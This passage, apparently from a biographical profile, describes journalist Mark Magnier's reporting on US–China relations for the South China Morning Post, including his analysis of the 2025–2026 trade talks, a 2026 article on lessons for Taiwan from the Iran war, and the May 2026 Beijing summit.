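On March 20, 2018, during his fellowship year at the University of Michigan, Magnier took part in Wallace House's annual Eisendrath Symposium, a public discussion in Ann Arbor about China's influence abroad. China had just changed its constitution to allow Xi to stay in power. The panel was to consider whether Beijing was already shaping what people in other countries read and watched, or whether such fears were overblown.

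The other speakers were Louisa Lim, who had reported from China for NPR and the BBC, and Dayo Aiyetan, who ran an investigative news agency in Nigeria. Mary Gallagher, a political scientist who directed the university's Center for Chinese Studies, moderated. Wallace House made a recording available, but its notice doesn't summarize anyone's remarks, and no published account of Magnier's has been found.

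The notice also describes him as a former bureau chief in all three Los Angeles Times cities. Roush made the same claim a year later, so it probably didn't begin with the South China Morning Post.

The date Magnier left the Journal is uncertain. In March 2018, Wallace House still described him as the paper's China economics editor, based in Beijing, although he was living in Michigan. He was probably on leave, so he may have stayed on the staff after he stopped doing the job in 2017. He had left by the time he moved to Washington in April 2019, and he may never have returned to work in Beijing.

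## Covering US–China relations from Washington

Magnier joined the South China Morning Post as US correspondent in April 2019, nine months into the trade war between the United States and China. He had spent about two decades explaining Asia, mostly to Americans, and his new job was to explain the United States to the readers of an Asian newspaper. His title is broad, and neither he nor the newspaper seems to have published a description of his duties, so his articles are the best guide to what the job involves.

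### What a Hong Kong newspaper wants from Washington

The South China Morning Post's *Our Company* describes the newspaper's mission as leading the worldwide conversation about Hong Kong, mainland China and Asia. Its *Corporate Overview* lists a global reach of 35 million and readers in 190 countries. These are the company's own figures, and "reach" is a loose measure, but they suggest why the newspaper pays for reporters in the United States. Many of its readers live outside Hong Kong and presumably come to it for news about China.

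The editors' favourite stories at the South China Morning Post suggest that they want coverage of American hearings and court cases as well as summits. *Taiwan arms, missing Chinese boy, Trump's Jimmy Lai appeal* lists seven US–China stories from December 2025. The first is about the openings that President Trump's upheaval of American foreign policy might give China, and another is about his appeal on behalf of Jimmy Lai, the jailed Hong Kong publisher. A similar list from May 2026 includes a US Senate hearing on China's nuclear weapons and a guilty verdict in New York in a case about an alleged Chinese "secret police station". Magnier took the photograph that accompanies the story about the verdict.

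### Alibaba's ownership

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company whose lessons in politeness Magnier had described in 2005, announced in December 2015 that it had agreed to buy the newspaper. According to ChinaFile's *R.I.P. SCMP?* (2015), the deal raised fears of growing mainland influence over Hong Kong and its free press. In a letter to readers on the day of the announcement, Joseph Tsai, Alibaba's executive vice chairman, promised that editors would make the daily decisions about coverage and argued that the world needed more varied reporting on China. According to ChinaFile, the letter only made people more anxious.

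The newspaper's Chinese-language website went offline on September 9, 2016, some months after Alibaba took over. The company gave little explanation, and ChinaFile reported concern that censorship might spread further. The newspaper now describes its own coverage as "intelligent, balanced and trustworthy".

Both episodes happened more than two years before Magnier arrived, and neither involved the Washington office. They are reasons to care about the newspaper's independence, but not evidence about his articles.

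### Diplomacy, trade and technology

Magnier's best-documented diplomatic assignment is the meeting in Anchorage on March 18, 2021. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, met Yang Jiechi, China's most senior foreign policy official, and Wang Yi, its foreign minister. The two sides traded accusations on camera for about an hour before the private talks began. The Alaska World Affairs Council then held an online conversation with Magnier, moderated by its chief executive, Lise Falskow. The council posted a recording, but nobody seems to have published a written account of his answers.

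He also covers the United Nations, including the House hearing of late April 2026. On May 1 he reported that China's UN envoy had condemned American sanctions and the war that the United States and Israel had started against Iran. China had just taken over the monthly presidency of the Security Council. The South China Morning Post lists the story in its running collection *Donald Trump's China policy*.

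Magnier returned to trade, which he had covered for the Journal of Commerce in 1994. On May 8, 2026, he reported that Trump had appealed against a US Court of International Trade ruling that struck down his 10% tax on imports from nearly every country. Trump had imposed the tax under Section 122, which allows temporary tariffs. Magnier explained that the appeal set up a fight over billions of dollars in refunds. He also wrote, without attribution, that the appeal was "piling on more chaos and global uncertainty". The uncertainty is hard to dispute, since importers didn't know whether they would get their money back, but "chaos" is his own judgement.

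The record is weakest on technology. No article by Magnier about artificial intelligence (AI) or government restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad has turned up, though he mentions both subjects in passing. An article of May 6, 2026, lists American export restrictions among the measures that a weaker China once had to accept, and his April article on Taiwan includes AI in a list of military technology that the United States was using against Iran.

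His colleagues have covered AI more directly. In May 2026 Lucy Quaggin wrote about the AI race between the US and China, and she and Yuanyue Dang reported that Trump had postponed an executive order on AI. Bochen Han covered technology policy, Congress and trade from Washington between 2022 and 2026, according to *Bochen Han*, a short profile from the Committee of 100. Because his colleagues covered the subject, Magnier had less need to write about it. AI is marginal in the articles found, but most of them are from a few months of 2026. He has worked in Washington for years and may well have written about chips or AI earlier.

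### Mixed signals before the October 2025 talks

On October 28, 2025, two days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, Magnier published a news analysis. Its headline is "Will Trump's love of unpredictability hinder Xi talks?" in the South China Morning Post's collection of stories connected with Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official.

Analysts and former officials told Magnier that Washington's contradictory messages made it harder to trust that either side would carry out a deal, whatever the leaders agreed on Thursday. A Chinese negotiator has little reason to make a difficult concession if another part of the American government may undo the bargain a week later. Magnier acknowledged that governments everywhere struggle to coordinate, but his sources thought the Trump administration was particularly bad at it.

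Unpredictability can also help a negotiator, because an opponent who can't tell what comes next may settle early to be safe. The two leaders agreed to a one-year trade truce that Thursday despite the mixed signals. But the confusion continued, and *Trump's 2026 trip to China* (2026), a South China Morning Post series page, lists a February report that a chaotic American team was unsettling plans for the next summit. The same page shows that the truce was still "on the cards" that month. The experts seem to have been right about the confusion but, at least up to then, too pessimistic about its consequences.

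### Eleven articles in eight weeks

Magnier's daily work is clearest in the spring of 2026, when the Iran war delayed Trump's visit to Beijing. The newspaper's collections, including the South China Morning Post's *Khushboo Razdan*, contain 11 articles with his byline between March 20 and May 15, though there may be others.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Why Trump's visit to China was late | Razdan, Magnier and Sim |
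| March 25 | New dates for the summit | Razdan and Magnier |
| March 26 | Trump's denial that he was desperate for a deal with Iran | Razdan and Magnier |
| April 2 | Trump's dismissal of Attorney General Pam Bondi | Magnier and Razdan |
| April 6 | What China might learn about Taiwan from the Iran war | Magnier |
| Late April | A House hearing on the United Nations | Magnier |
| May 1 | China's criticism of the United States at the UN | Magnier |
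| May 6 | Trade disputes behind the summit | Magnier |
| May 8 | Trump's tariff appeal | Magnier |
| May 9 | Xi's stronger position before the summit | Magnier |
| May 15 | The results of the summit | Magnier, Frontado, Sim and Quaggin |

Most of these articles are about China, but the one on Bondi is ordinary White House news. A correspondent in a small office has to cover some such news too.

The White House said Trump had asked for a delay so that he could stay at home and manage the war. In the March 20 article, Razdan, Magnier and Dewey Sim reported that the two governments had also spent months frustrated with each other and expecting different things from the visit. Their reporting adds to the official explanation without disproving it, since the war would have been enough to explain a delay by itself.

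### What the Iran war might teach China about Taiwan

On April 6, Magnier (2026) published *How lessons from Iran war could shape mainland China's calculus on Taiwan*, the first of three articles on the consequences of the Iran war. He asked what China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would learn from watching the United States fight. China hasn't fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has to learn from other countries' wars.

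He reported that American and Israeli aircraft had hit more than 13,000 targets and destroyed Iran's air defences. By some accounts, American interceptors had shot down 92% of their targets. But Iranian drones had killed American troops, and in the confusion of one swarm, Kuwait had shot down three American F-15s. The Pentagon had also moved THAAD missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East.

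These facts matter for Taiwan because interceptors cost far more than the drones they stop, so a defence can succeed on most days and still run out of ammunition. Some Iranian drones cost as little as $20,000, while the interceptors cost millions. If defenders shot down 92 of 100 such drones with one $2 million interceptor each, they would spend $184 million to stop $1.84 million worth of drones, and eight would still get through.

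Magnier wrote that the PLA halved its size in the decades after the 1991 Gulf War showed China how far behind its forces were. This looks wrong, since the PLA shrank by about a third, from roughly 3 million people in 1991 to about 2 million now. "Halved" is about right only if the count starts in the early 1980s, when the PLA had more than 4 million. The mistake doesn't affect his argument that China traded troop numbers for better technology.

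Magnier relies mainly on five named Americans for the article's judgements. David Finkelstein of CNA, a research institute, said air power alone might not defeat a determined country that could withstand the attacks. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security called Iran "a sponge for US military power", because every missile fired there is one fewer for a war in Asia. This is the article's best argument that the war helped China. But the advantage shrinks as American factories replace the missiles, and Magnier doesn't say how long that would take.

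Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute gave the main reason for caution, which was that China couldn't capture Taiwan with drones, even though it could fire more salvoes than American interceptors could stop. It would have to carry soldiers across the Taiwan Strait and keep them supplied. Magnier pointed out that China would then be the side with expensive ships that its enemies could attack with cheap weapons. Because Iran was defending itself, much of what worked for it would work better for Taiwan than for an invader.

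Taiwan could also copy Iran by making the war expensive for everyone else. Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, and about 20% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Taiwan Strait. If insurers refused to cover container ships there, China's economy would suffer badly. Stokes pointed out that Taiwan's would too, although a country fighting for its existence might accept that. He also thought Taiwan would be less willing than Iran to threaten the world economy for leverage.

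The experts were least convincing on whether China could win by removing Taiwan's leaders. When American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the government there quickly gave in. In Iran, the United States and Israel had excellent intelligence and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, but the regime survived. Dennis Blasko, a former military attaché in Beijing, said China might conclude that such an attack was more feasible than people had thought, since it probably had good intelligence on the island. But good intelligence only helps China reach the leaders, and Taiwan's government could survive their removal, as Iran's did.

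Magnier's own framing is most visible when he writes about Trump. He says that Trump "initially seemed to believe" he could avoid a long war, that he was "struggling for an exit", and that his political fortunes were "sagging". Magnier cites falling poll ratings and rising petrol prices in support but gives no figures. He also says that the United States had apparently ignored a "truism" of military aviation, then quotes Finkelstein, who said only that air power "may not be sufficient" against a resilient enemy. Finkelstein's weaker claim is safer, because NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo ended without a ground invasion.

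The article's biggest limitation is that it has no Chinese, Taiwanese or Iranian sources. It describes what Americans who study the PLA expect it to learn, and Magnier makes that clear by attributing the lessons to analysts and former American officials. Chinese officers rarely discuss war plans with foreign reporters, but a Taiwanese specialist would have been easier to find and could have said whether the island was preparing to fight as Iran had.

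Finkelstein warned that the war was "still unfolding", and a ceasefire began within days. It was still in place on May 20, when Trump said negotiations with Iran were in their final stages, according to a story in *Lucy Quaggin*, the South China Morning Post's collection of that reporter's work.

### The May 2026 summit

Magnier wrote two articles previewing the Beijing summit of May 14 and 15. In the first, published on May 6, trade experts told him that serious conflict was building despite the friendly language. In the second, on May 9, he wrote that Trump was travelling to China weakened by an unpopular war and court defeats over his tariffs. Felicia Pullam, a former Commerce Department official, told Magnier that the United States still had substantial leverage, but that "the perception of leverage has taken a hit". Tariffs and technology restrictions can still hurt China even when Trump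 looks weak, but the perception matters because Xi had less reason to make concessions if he expected courts or voters to restrain Trump.

The summit report of May 15 fits that forecast. The South China Morning Post lists four reporters on it, with Magnier first, so it isn't clear which parts he wrote. They saw fine ceremony and few results, in what they called a "quick US assessment" published as Trump arrived home. Xi, by contrast, called the visit "historical" and said the two sides had reached an important consensus, according to the Chinese summary that the South China Morning Post quoted later that month.

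The summit report opens with a quotation about unmet expectations, but four days earlier two of the same reporters, Teresa Elena Frontado and Quaggin, had written that expectations of major breakthroughs were limited. Both statements could be true if business groups had hoped for more than diplomats had, but readers needed to know whose expectations the leaders had failed to meet. The speed of the report is another reason for caution, because governments often publish the details of trade agreements weeks after the leaders announce them.

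### His position in December 2026

The summit report is the latest article found under Magnier's name. A photograph he took appeared a little later in the newspaper's list of May stories, but he could have taken it at any time during the New York case. Roush gave his title as US correspondent in 2019, as did the Alaska World Affairs Council in 2021, and no notice of a promotion, new job or retirement has been found since. He probably still held the post in December 2026, but nothing published after May confirms it.
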